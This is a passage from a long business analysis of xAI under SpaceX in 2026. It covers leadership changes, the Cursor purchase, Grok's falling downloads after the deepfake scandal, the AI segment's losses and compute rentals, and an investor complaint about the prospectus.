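The most prominent recruits were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who came from Cursor in March. By April they were leading the whole product team, which covered the main Grok chatbot, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine, according to 1001rss' *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. These products fell within two of the four areas Musk had created in February.

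The April reorganisation also named people to lead model training. Beibin Li, a former researcher at Microsoft and Meta, was to run post-training for Grok Code. Xuhui Jia, previously at Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu were to run training for images and video. The three are closer to like-for-like replacements, although some may already have worked at the lab. The team leaders who quit in May are unnamed and may include some of them.

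Musk also went back to applicants whom xAI had rejected. This was probably quicker than starting a new search, because they had already shown an interest in the lab. It also fits his view that the company had been built badly, since managers who hired poorly had probably rejected some good applicants. But a good researcher rejected in 2024 could easily have been working for a rival by 2026, and the number who accepted is unknown.

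The lab laid people off during the same recruitment drive, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Offers AI Coding Startup Cursor $60B*. It may therefore have had almost as many engineers in May as in February, but fewer who knew how earlier versions of Grok were made.

### Managers from SpaceX

In April two SpaceX software directors took over work that all the models depend on. Daniel Dueri became head of computing infrastructure, and Matt Monson, who directed Starlink's software, became head of data.

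In June, Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had joined SpaceX in 2021, took over the human data team from Diego Pasini. The team includes the tutors who help train Grok. Bloomberg, which saw the internal note announcing the change, described Pasini as a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. The Daily Tribune (2026) reported that Pasini had run the team for all of that time, but it may have confused his time at the company with his time leading the team.

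Garabedian had worked on Starlink's deployments in Ukraine and on customer operations. That experience is useful for recruiting hundreds of specialists, assigning their work and checking the results. Deciding which examples Grok needs takes a different skill, so he would depend on researchers who know where the model fails.

Dueri's transfer is probably the easiest to justify, because Starlink and a large AI cluster both need software that keeps thousands of machines working together when some fail. Fortune (2026) also reported that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in August and wanted 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. An expansion that large needs people who can get things built as well as people who understand neural networks.

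Monson's appointment looks riskier. Experience with satellite software should help with moving and storing huge amounts of data, but it may not help with choosing the mix of pretraining data. A manager can leave that choice to specialists if enough of them have stayed.

The Daily Tribune described Garabedian's move as part of Musk's growing reliance on SpaceX executives he trusted as the share sale approached. Musk may have valued trust as much as expertise, especially after losing at least three of the four area heads he chose in February.

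Musk oversees the lab as chief executive of SpaceX. The appointments made in April and June are the clearest evidence of who works under him, though some may have changed since.

| Responsibility | Leader | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Grok products | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor |
| Post-training for Grok Code | Beibin Li | Microsoft and Meta |
| Image and video training | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Google DeepMind (Jia) |
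| Computing infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | SpaceX software |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | Unclear |
| Data | Matt Monson | Starlink software |
| Human data | Jack Garabedian | Starlink |

### Why SpaceX wanted Cursor

Musk had said publicly that Grok was behind in coding, and his employees seemed to agree. xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for programming. But Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt it because other tools worked better, and that some staff inside the lab used Anthropic's Claude.

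Some of SpaceXAI's engineers chose Claude over Grok for coding, even though they presumably had easy access to Grok and good reasons to want it to succeed. This is stronger evidence of a gap between the two than a small difference on a benchmark. Their choice also made the gap harder to close, because a coding tool improves partly through complaints and corrections from its daily users, and SpaceXAI lost that feedback from some of its most knowledgeable testers.

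Cursor, formally called Anysphere, had the user base that SpaceX lacked. Four MIT alumni founded the company in 2022, and by April 2026 its editor had more than a million daily users, according to PitchBook (2026). But Anthropic's Claude Code was taking customers from it, and The Decoder reported that Cursor wanted to use SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer to make its own models much better.

### From option to purchase

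On 19 April, Cursor gave SpaceX an exclusive call option, the right to buy the company at an agreed price, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*. SpaceX announced the arrangement two days later. It would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).

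According to SpaceX's prospectus, the $10 billion consisted of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred services fee. SpaceX would owe Cursor both fees if it gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously broken it. Most of the money was therefore tied to a second agreement, under which SpaceX supplied computing power and the two companies worked together on models, including Grok.

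Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026) described SpaceX's deal with Cursor as a hedge, since SpaceX could decide against the purchase and still keep any improvements to Grok. Once SpaceX had signed, walking away would cost $10 billion, so completing the $60 billion purchase would cost only $50 billion more. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reported that Cursor had been about to raise $2 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and Nvidia at a valuation of $50 billion.

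SpaceX told regulators on 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, that it would go ahead with buying Cursor. Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* reported that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary in an all-stock deal. By waiting until after the listing, SpaceX could pay with shares that had a public price.

The agreement fixed the value of the payment but not the number of shares, which depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before completion. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* put the cost at about 2% of SpaceX, based on a market value of $2.5 trillion. The share price then fell, which made the purchase more expensive for existing shareholders. At the 4 August close of $125.33, $60 billion equalled about 479 million shares, or 3.5% of the 13.58 billion that SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) listed as outstanding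 in mid-October.

The deal closed on or around 15 August. The same day, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) attributes the account to five anonymous insiders and adds that Musk contrasted the lab with Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their industries.

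### What the purchase brought in

It is unclear how many engineers came with Cursor, but they were used to working together on a successful coding product. Milich and Ginsberg could not have provided such a team on their own.

SpaceX was more specific about the data. It wanted programmers' prompts, the successive versions of their code, and their decisions about how to structure software. If a programmer asks for a function, rejects the first version, changes two lines of the second and then runs it successfully, the finished code on a public website would show only the last step. Cursor may have a record of the whole exchange, so a model could also learn from the rejected answer and the correction.

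Cursor also had paying customers. PitchBook put its annual revenue at $2 billion in April, and Sacra later put it at $4 billion. Both figures project recent sales over a full year. Sacra estimated that Grok, the product Cursor was meant to improve, brought in only about $500 million in 2025.

Sacra estimates that Cursor lost money on those sales, with a gross margin of about −20%, so serving its customers cost around $1.20 for every dollar they paid. SpaceX might reduce that cost by running Cursor on its own models and chips. However, The Next Web noted that SpaceX had also promised computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and that it was unclear how Cursor would fit in.

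The April announcement may have contributed to one of the departures, though this is only a guess. The leader of the lab's coding team left within weeks of it, when a company with a much more popular coding product was probably about to join SpaceX.

### The Grok Imagine layoffs

In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, within about a week, The Information reported. Only a few employees remained to keep the tool running, according to TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. Customers could still use it, but its future was uncertain with so few staff.

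The cut was slightly larger than the minimum of 50 departures that The Information reported in May, and much faster, since the spring departures took up to 101 days. The two groups may not be strictly comparable, because the spring figure covers researchers and engineers, while the 60 could include designers and other staff.

The bigger difference is that the company itself chose to lay off most of one team in November, while the spring departures included resignations and several team leaders whom Musk had apparently wanted to keep. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence of whether SpaceXAI could keep its staff, and better evidence of what it considered worth paying for.

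TMTPost cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the lab was moving resources to AI coding tools and to Grok Bot, an agent product. This explanation did not come from SpaceX, but it is plausible, since SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a coding company.

Computing power may have been another reason Imagine was sidelined. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, so making video usually takes far more computing than answering a question in text. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) links the decision to the money SpaceX could earn by renting out its AI chips, or GPUs. It also reports that Musk warned engineers they could be fired for "wasting GPUs".

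Imagine had been one of Musk's four main areas in February. It lost its leader, Guodong Zhang, in March and had new training leads by April, but kept only a handful of staff after the November cut. The lab probably also lost some of its remaining knowledge of world models, a closely related field.

### Did the newcomers have the missing skills?

In coding, the lab probably gained more than it had lost. It gained Milich, Ginsberg and then all of Cursor, whose product programmers already used. Cursor's contribution to Grok 4.5 also shows that its engineers could help improve a model as well as sell one.

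Before the deal, Cursor's own model turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to The Decoder, so someone else had done the pretraining. Adapting a model well takes skill, particularly in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a team doesn't learn how to build a new base model by doing it.

PitchBook interpreted the purchase of Cursor as a bet that computing power had limited Cursor's success. xAI's own experience is a reason for caution, since Grok fell behind despite having Colossus. Buying Cursor would help xAI much more if the lab lacked good coding data and product experience, which Cursor could supply, than if it lacked people who knew how to pretrain a leading model.

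The managers from SpaceX don't obviously fill that gap either. They may help the lab build data centres faster and run them more reliably, which would give researchers more computing power. But the researchers who stayed and experienced recruits like Devendra Chaplot still have to decide how to use it.

SpaceX could probably have afforded to keep more of the people who left. The $10 billion it would have owed for not buying Cursor equals $200 million for each of 50 leavers, far more than most of them could have expected from Meta. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Cursor deal also brought in a growing business, and a retention bonus would not have kept people Musk wanted to dismiss or who no longer believed in the lab.

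SpaceX now also has to keep Cursor's engineers, most of whom would be as free to join Anthropic or Meta as the people who left in the spring.

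## Grok's downloads and users in 2026

Monthly downloads of the Grok app fell by almost 60% between January and April 2026. SpaceXAI was losing staff that spring, but downloads began falling when few of the 50 had left. A scandal over sexualised images explains more of the fall than the departures do.

### The download estimates

Grok app downloads fell from a peak of more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today. These are the best-known figures, published by The Wall Street Journal and compiled by AppMagic, which tracks the popularity of mobile apps.

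Apple and Google don't publish monthly downloads for individual apps, so these numbers are estimates. Firms that make such estimates typically start from an app's position in the public store charts. They then use apps whose real download counts they know, often because the developers share them, to work out roughly how many downloads each position represents. This method detects large changes in one app's popularity well, but two firms' estimates of the actual number can differ a lot.

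Similarweb estimated about 16 million Grok downloads for January. AIGazine (2026) reports that this was up from roughly 11 million in December, and that the app's monthly users rose from about 47 million to just over 60 million. An earlier AIGazine article gives 10 million downloads and 41 million users for November. January was the fourth month of growth in a row, so the app was already growing before its best month.

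Similarweb's December figure and AppMagic's April figure differ partly because the firms use different methods. But AppMagic's estimate for January was higher than Similarweb's. If AppMagic's estimates are usually higher, Grok was getting fewer downloads in April than in late 2025, and had lost more than it gained in January. Barchart (2026) reports that a third firm, Sensor Tower, found that downloads in April and May were 22% lower than a year earlier.

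Grok's April downloads look less bad when compared with its monthly average for its first year. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* put the app at close to 100 million downloads about a year after its launch, or a little over 8 million a month. But the market for chatbot apps grew by 152% in the year to January, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), so an average month was no longer enough for Grok to keep up.

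### What each number counts

Downloads count only new installs, so they can collapse while an app keeps most of its users, which is roughly what happened to Grok. Sensor Tower estimated that Grok's monthly users in April and May were only 5% below the previous quarter's. The app's average daily users fell faster, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, according to Similarweb data in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

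SpaceX gave a much larger figure in its prospectus, where it estimated that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features at least once in the 30 days to 31 March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025. The total includes people who use Grok inside X, for instance to have a post explained, and who may never have installed the Grok app. SpaceX counts only registered accounts and tries not to count anyone twice.

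The 117 million were among the about 550 million monthly users that the prospectus reports for Grok and X combined. Chowdhry (2026), in *SpaceX*, instead gives the 550 million as X's users alone. Grok's share of the combined users rose from 17% to 21% in three months.

SpaceX's count rose by 31% in a quarter when downloads were falling. SpaceX compared December with March and left out the January peak, so the count could have climbed well above 117 million and then partly fallen back. Use inside X may also have grown while use of the app fell. Similarweb counted 47 million app users in December, about half of SpaceX's 89 million, which suggests that many people already used Grok without the app.

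Chowdhry reports that Grok and X together have about 1.9 million paying users and earned about $365 million from subscriptions in 2025. Even if all of those subscribers used Grok, they would be only 1.6% of the 117 million, and some presumably subscribed for X.

Raw Story's *WSJ reports Elon Musk's Grok is decreasing in popularity* (2026) cites a survey in which 0.174% of AI users paid for Grok in the second quarter, compared with 0.173% earlier in the year. That would be about 17 people in a sample of 10,000, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change. Still, there is no sign that the number of subscribers fell by nearly as large a percentage as downloads did.

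### Grok and its rivals

Grok's share of daily chatbot app use rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT had 45.3% and Google's Gemini 25.2%. But Similarweb ranked Grok second worldwide that month, ahead of Gemini. The firms may cover different countries or phones, or define a daily user differently.

By April, Similarweb ranked Grok fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Grok's number of daily users also fell, so its drop in rank wasn't only due to rivals growing faster.

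ChatGPT was also losing market share, mainly because the market had more competitors. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that its share had dropped below half, though Apptopia's data had already put it below half in January. The ChatGPT app still grew, reaching one billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower data cited in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). SpaceX's figure of 117 million for Grok is less than an eighth of that, even though it includes people who used Grok only inside X.

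### Comparing the dates

| 2026 | Grok app | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| January | Downloads peaked at 16 million (Similarweb) or more than 20 million (AppMagic) | SpaceX had not yet bought the lab |
| February | Downloads below the January peak | Wu, Ba and Pohlen left |
| March | 13.9 million average daily users | Zhang, Dai and Nordeen left; Kroiss told people he was leaving |
| April | 8.3 million downloads; 12.2 million average daily users | The last co-founders had gone or were going |
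| First half of May | Monthly users slightly below the first quarter | Coding, world model and voice leaders left |

Downloads peaked in January, so they must already have been lower in February, when the departures after the purchase were only beginning. The leaders of the coding, world model and voice teams left after downloads had fallen to 8.3 million, so their departures cannot have caused any of that decline.

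The earlier exits are harder to rule out by date alone, but it is difficult to see how they could have reduced downloads so quickly. People who downloaded Grok in April got a model whose training had mostly finished before the purchase or soon after it. The old pretraining team did most of the work even on Grok 4.5, which was released in July. Losing engineers can slow repairs and new features within weeks, and some users may have noticed, but it seems very unlikely that this put off more than half of the people who would otherwise have installed the app.

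The fall in downloads may itself have led some staff to leave, since seeing Grok lose ground to Claude and Gemini gave them one more reason to accept an offer from a rival. Some former employees said in February that Grok's sexual content had disillusioned people at the lab, so the scandal may have contributed both to the departures and to the fall in downloads.

### The deepfake scandal

In January, people were using Grok to make thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, according to Social Media Today. The victims included celebrities and children. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributes much of the January growth in downloads to the feature that made these images. If that is right, the peak was a poor baseline for Grok's decline, because many of the new users had come for something the company could not keep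 offering.

Several countries responded with bans or restrictions, and xAI limited the image tools, making some of Grok's functions available only to paying users. Regulators in the UK and the EU opened investigations, and French police raided X's offices in Paris, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). By the week in February when Wu and Ba resigned, FOX 41 Yakima was already describing a consumer backlash and scrutiny in several countries.

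The limits explain the fall better than bad publicity alone, since downloads peaked in January while the scandal was in the news. Once free users could no longer make the images, anyone who wanted Grok for that purpose had little reason to install it. The limits also affected people who had used the image tools harmlessly and didn't want to pay. Few of them seem to have subscribed, since the share of paying users in the survey didn't change. But the limits were part of the response to the scandal, so the download figures can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

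The end of the craze does not fully explain the decline. Grok had been growing since the autumn, so if the craze had only added temporary users, downloads should have settled at about their late 2025 level or higher. They probably fell below it. The end of the craze also does not easily explain Sensor Tower's comparison with the spring of 2025, because that spring came before the craze.

Better rivals are the most likely reason for the rest of the decline. They gave people who were unhappy with Grok an alternative, and Grok was behind in coding, which had become one of the main uses of AI. Competition had not prevented Grok from growing earlier, since Gemini was already strong in January, when Grok set its record. According to Apptopia, use of chatbot apps in the United States did not peak until May, so a shrinking market does not explain why Grok was losing daily users in April.

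### From summer to autumn

Daily use of chatbot apps in the United States, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, fell for three months in a row after May and by August was 13.9% below its peak. Copilot lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July. A fall in Grok's use that summer would therefore be weak evidence of a problem specific to Grok.

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and the publicity lifted its app above Grok in daily downloads for a single day, according to Blacker (2026). Kimi remained far behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This is one small sign that Grok's usual lead over a much smaller rival was narrow enough for a burst of publicity to erase briefly.

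On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) did not say how many people use Grok. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said token consumption had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5, and the company reported higher subscription revenue from Grok and X. Token consumption measures how much work the models do, so it could triple with hardly any new users. An AI agent that spends an hour repairing software can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions.

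EconoTimes was still reporting the March count on 11 November, in *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Newer figures are for Grok Bot, an agent launched in August that can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices. Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026) reported that it had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. Shotwell said businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers.

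These figures don't show a recovery from the spring. The 800,000 are paying customers who used Grok Bot in one week, while the 117 million include anyone who tried any of Grok's AI features in a month, mostly for free. Some of the 800,000 may already have been subscribers. Doubling in a month is also easier for a product that is two months old. But Grok Bot's growth shows that, at least three months after The Information counted the departures, the lab could still launch something people would pay for.

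Keeping those customers is expensive, because an agent takes many steps to finish a task and each step uses computing power. On 1 November a user asked Musk to reset an allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He had said on the October earnings call that customers were using the bot more each week. Osmonbekov notes that heavier use can raise SpaceX's costs without raising its revenue.

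## The $6.4 billion loss, Musk's defence and what investors were told

The lab had expensive products before Grok Bot. In 2025 the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.355 billion on revenue of $3.201 billion, according to SpaceX's prospectus. News reports in May 2026 mentioned that loss alongside the departures. The Standard reported the loss in one paragraph and the departure of more than 50 people in the next, so a quick reader could easily have concluded that one caused the other.

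### What the loss consisted of

An operating loss is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue, before interest and tax. The AI segment's costs were $9.556 billion, made up of $5.064 billion for research and development, $2.178 billion for the direct cost of providing the services, $1.827 billion for sales, management and legal work, and the rest for restructuring.

SpaceX also publishes a much smaller loss for the segment, $1.237 billion. This is its adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation, share awards to staff, restructuring and impairments.

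| AI segment, 2025 | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Operating loss | 6,355 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 3,568 |
| Share awards | 1,063 |
| Restructuring | 487 |
| Loss without those three costs | 1,237 |

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years a company uses it. If a lab buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to use it for five years, it records a cost of $6,000 a year, even if it paid the full price upfront. Amortisation does the same for things that aren't physical, such as software or a brand acquired in a takeover.

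Investors often look at a loss without depreciation because it is closer to the cash a business uses day to day, but this can be misleading for an AI lab. Chips go out of date quickly, and a lab that stopped replacing them would soon have nothing competitive to train on. The AI segment spent $12.727 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025, over three times its depreciation for the year. Adding that spending to the adjusted loss shows that the segment used roughly $14 billion more than it brought in, before interest. Both the operating loss and, to a far greater extent, the adjusted loss therefore understate how much money SpaceX had to find.

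Share awards cost no cash when a company grants them, but they give employees part of the business at the other shareholders' expense. Without them, SpaceX would presumably have had to pay higher salaries.

The restructuring charge stems from Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and the job cuts that followed, not from Grok. SpaceX attributes the increase in 2025 to the cost of settling with former Twitter employees.

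### Why the departures did not cause it

The 2025 accounts end on 31 December, 33 days before SpaceX bought xAI. The more than 50 people The Information counted all left after that date, so their departures can't have caused any of the loss.

The figure also covers X, which SpaceX's recast accounts include from 2023 onwards. In 2023 and 2024, nearly all of the segment's revenue came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data licensing.

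But X does not explain why the loss grew so much from $1.561 billion in 2024. Research and development costs rose by $3.888 billion, 72% of the total increase in costs, and SpaceX says this spending mainly went on training Grok. Of that $3.888 billion rise, depreciation of the chips accounted for $1.673 billion, infrastructure and rented cloud computing for $1.440 billion, and staff pay and overheads for $775 million.

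The loss could have contributed to the departures by giving the owner a reason to cut jobs, but the accounts for the first quarter of 2026 don't suggest that the business was saving on staff. Pay was $262 million higher than a year earlier in research and development, and $148 million higher in sales and administration. These amounts include share awards, so the increases may partly reflect more valuable shares.

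Letting 50 people go would have saved little compared with the 2025 loss. If each had cost the lab $2 million a year, which is only a guess, the saving would have been $100 million a year, or 1.6% of that loss.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

SpaceX's prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to computing power at Colossus. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue and more than twice its operating loss.

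The deal made financial sense, but it added to the doubts about Grok. In the same week, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that Meta could start selling cloud computing if it ended up with more data centres than it needed. It was natural to see SpaceX's deal as the same kind of fallback for a company with spare capacity.

Musk called the arrangement short-term and wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". ICTbusiness later reported that SpaceX signed cloud agreements worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, and named Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI as customers. Anthropic alone would pay more than that in a year at the full monthly rate, so the firm commitments may be short, which would fit Musk's description, or the total may leave out payments that a customer could still cancel.

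A short commitment would help Musk if he wanted the chips back. It would also be a risk for SpaceX, which would still own the data centres if Anthropic left. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026), SpaceX's second-quarter filing lists a buyer, identified only as "Customer B", that accounted for 19.5% of the company's total revenue. The Next Web takes this to be Anthropic.

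That share comes to about $1.5 billion. Eight weeks at the full price would have been nearly $2.3 billion, so if Customer B is Anthropic, it probably started paying some time after the announcement on 6 May or paid less at first. Three months at the full price would have come to $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue.

Renting out chips did not necessarily leave Grok with fewer, because SpaceX's total computing capacity grew. SpaceX had about 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts in its account of the second quarter. SpaceX's capacity figures do not show how much of the total went to customers, so they do not establish whether Grok's researchers had more computing capacity to work with.

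### Musk's defence

In late May, Musk answered the doubts on X. He conceded that it "remains to be seen" whether xAI was the best, but added, "I will never give up." He compared the lab with SpaceX, which he said "had achieved nothing of note after 3 years" and which people had written off as dead after six. He asked readers to see where things stood three years later, in the spring of 2029.

The comparison is fair in terms of age. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and xAI in 2023, so in May 2026 xAI was about as old as SpaceX had been when it had little to show. If anything, xAI had done more by that age, with several generations of Grok and one of the world's largest computing clusters.

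It is much weaker as a prediction. People remember SpaceX's early failures because the company survived them, but plenty of companies that others wrote off after six years failed. SpaceX also had time to recover because its rivals did not bring out a better rocket every few months. An AI lab that falls behind has to catch up with companies that are still improving quickly.

Waiting for results also costs far more this time. SpaceX says it has raised over $9 billion in equity since 2002 to develop its rockets and satellite internet business. Its AI segment spent more than that on data centres and equipment in 2025 alone.

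Musk's promise to continue counters the suspicion that he had lost interest in Grok, and his later spending supports that promise. In the posts that The Standard quotes, however, he did not say who would build the models or mention the people who had left. He may have felt he had already dealt with the subject in March, when he said he was rebuilding the lab.

### The segment's results in 2026

The segment's operating loss fell from $2.47 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second (Fortune, 2026) once the rent began to arrive.

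| AI segment, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating result | −2.47 | −1.26 | Probably a profit |
| Capital spending | 7.72 | 15.8 | 16.44 |

The first quarter was the last without the Anthropic deal. Revenue was only $91 million higher than a year earlier because advertising fell by $100 million while SpaceX rebuilt X's advertising system. Research and development cost $2.379 billion, up from $908 million. Depreciation of chips was again the largest part of the increase.

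In the second quarter, new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and the loss roughly halved. Adjusted EBITDA rose from negative $609 million to $1.15 billion, the segment's first positive result on that measure as an AI business. Fortune called it the segment's first positive result, but the recast accounts also show positive adjusted EBITDA for 2023 and 2024, when the segment was mostly X.

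The gain came sooner than investors might have guessed from the prospectus. On 3 June SpaceX wrote that it expected "a multi-year investment horizon" before new computing capacity produced sustained positive adjusted EBITDA, but adjusted EBITDA was positive in the quarter that ended 27 days later. SpaceX had already signed the Anthropic deal, so it must have known that a lot of revenue was coming. However, one positive quarter doesn't contradict a forecast about sustained results, and companies have good reason to be cautious in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over promises that fail.

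SpaceX's shares still fell by as much as 11% after the August results. The Next Web blamed the capital spending, which was well above Wall Street's expectations. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) put the AI segment's share of that spending at $15.8 billion for the quarter. Executives said each AI investment would pay for itself within a year.

That promise seemed less far-fetched after the third quarter. Gerut reports that segment revenue was $7.56 billion, above the $6.47 billion analysts had expected. But higher revenue does not necessarily mean a profit, and part of the increase came from the purchase of Cursor.

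SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion for the quarter, and its Connectivity segment earned $2.37 billion. The three segments' results added up to the company's total in earlier periods, so AI and Space together made an estimated $420 million.

Space lost $662 million in the first quarter and $542 million in the second. If it lost money again, the AI segment earned more than $420 million. Space's revenue rose sharply, to $1.77 billion, so it may have broken even or made a profit. But the AI segment lost money only if Space earned more than $420 million in one quarter, and Space's best annual profit from 2023 to 2025 was $21 million.

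The profit can be roughly checked against the segment's costs, which rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. If costs in the third quarter of 2025 matched the average for the last three quarters of that year, about $2.6 billion, then costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $7.2 billion and the profit was about $300 million. If they were well above that average, perhaps because the Twitter settlement fell in that quarter, the segment only broke even. The best guess is a profit of a few hundred million dollars.

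The profit may be hard to keep. The segment spent about $40 billion on data centres and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. If everything it bought lasted five years, that would add $8 billion a year to depreciation, more than the 2025 operating loss. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that finance chief Bret Johnsen expects SpaceX to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion across all its businesses in the fourth quarter. That would bring the year's total to $83 billion to $88 billion, compared with the forecast of about $70 billion that Gerut had cited.

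The operating figures exclude interest. SpaceX's interest expense was $217 million higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, partly because of borrowing by the AI segment.

### How much of the revenue came from Grok

Very little of the improvement seems to have come from Grok. Without the new cloud agreements, the segment's second-quarter revenue was about $960 million, up about 30% from the $737 million Engadget gives for a year earlier. That $960 million includes advertising on X, subscriptions to X and data licensing as well as Grok.

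In the third quarter, advertising brought in $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure" the other $7.022 billion, according to EconoTimes, which cites SpaceX's filing. The larger figure combines revenue from computing rentals, Cursor, data licensing, and subscriptions to Grok and X. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater use of Grok, but did not publish separate amounts for Cursor or Grok.

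A rough division is still possible. Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion at the full monthly price. SpaceX owned Cursor for about 46 days of the quarter. If Cursor was earning $4 billion a year, as Sacra estimated, it added about $500 million in that time.

| Third-quarter revenue of the AI segment | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Advertising on X | 0.54 | Reported |
| Computing rent from Anthropic | 3.75 | Three months at the full price |
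| Cursor | 0.5 | 46 days at Sacra's annual figure |
| Google and other computing customers, Grok, X subscriptions and data | 2.8 | What remains |
| Total | 7.56 | Reported |

Grok's part of the last $2.8 billion is probably small. At the end of March, 1.9 million people paid for one of Grok's own subscriptions. If they paid an average of $30 a month, they brought in about $170 million a quarter. Even three times that amount would have been less than 7% of the segment's revenue in the third quarter. This estimate excludes revenue from Grok Bot and sales to businesses. The lab also has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which is less than Anthropic pays in rent over five days.

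The prospectus corrects two of Chowdhry's subscription figures. The 1.9 million subscribers were Grok's alone, and another 4.4 million people paid for X. The $365 million was how much subscription revenue grew from 2024 to 2025, so the total must have been higher.

Grok's paying subscribers more than doubled in the first quarter, from 0.9 million at the end of December, even though app downloads were falling for much of that time and co-founders were leaving. SpaceX's March count included SuperGrok Lite, a plan whose name suggests a lower price, but the December count did not, so some of the new subscribers may have been paying less. The increase still suggests that neither the deepfake scandal nor the turmoil at the lab had deterred the people most willing to pay.

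The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing is poor evidence that the lab had recovered from its staff losses. SpaceX needs engineers to keep the data centre running, but Anthropic brings its own researchers and models, so SpaceX could have collected the rent even if it had lost everyone who knew how to pretrain Grok. Patra and Kapadia wrote in August that cloud services were likely to remain the segment's largest source of growth.

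The rent also depends on other AI companies being able to keep paying it. EconoTimes cites the analyst Craig Moffett, who argues that the building boom can last only if businesses outside the technology industry eventually pay for AI products. SpaceX did not say how much of the segment's revenue came from outside the industry.

### The complaint about the prospectus

On 16 June, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. SOC advises pension funds linked to trade unions. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC wrote that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI and so kept investors from making a fully informed decision.

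SOC's main example was the departure of xAI's co-founders. Most of those still there when SpaceX bought the company had left by late March, and SOC said the prospectus of 3 June did not mention this. SOC pointed in particular to the note on "subsequent events", in which a company describes important events after the period its accounts cover. SpaceX used that note to discuss the purchase of xAI. SOC also objected that the prospectus omitted Musk's March post about rebuilding the lab.

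SpaceX did refer to staff changes in general terms. In its risk section, it wrote that combining businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", and that its work on AI continued to involve "changes in personnel", reorganisations and acquisitions. It described these changes as already happening, which is more candid than warning that they might happen. But the phrase "changes in personnel" gave no indication of the scale of the departures, which included every co-founder except the chief executive.

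SOC was already a critic of SpaceX. It owned no shares in the company and had warned investors against buying them, because it thought the company's rules made its managers too hard to hold to account. In May it had asked the SEC to check SpaceX's financial disclosures and make sure that its auditor was independent. Whatever SOC's views, anyone can read the prospectus to check whether it left out the exits.

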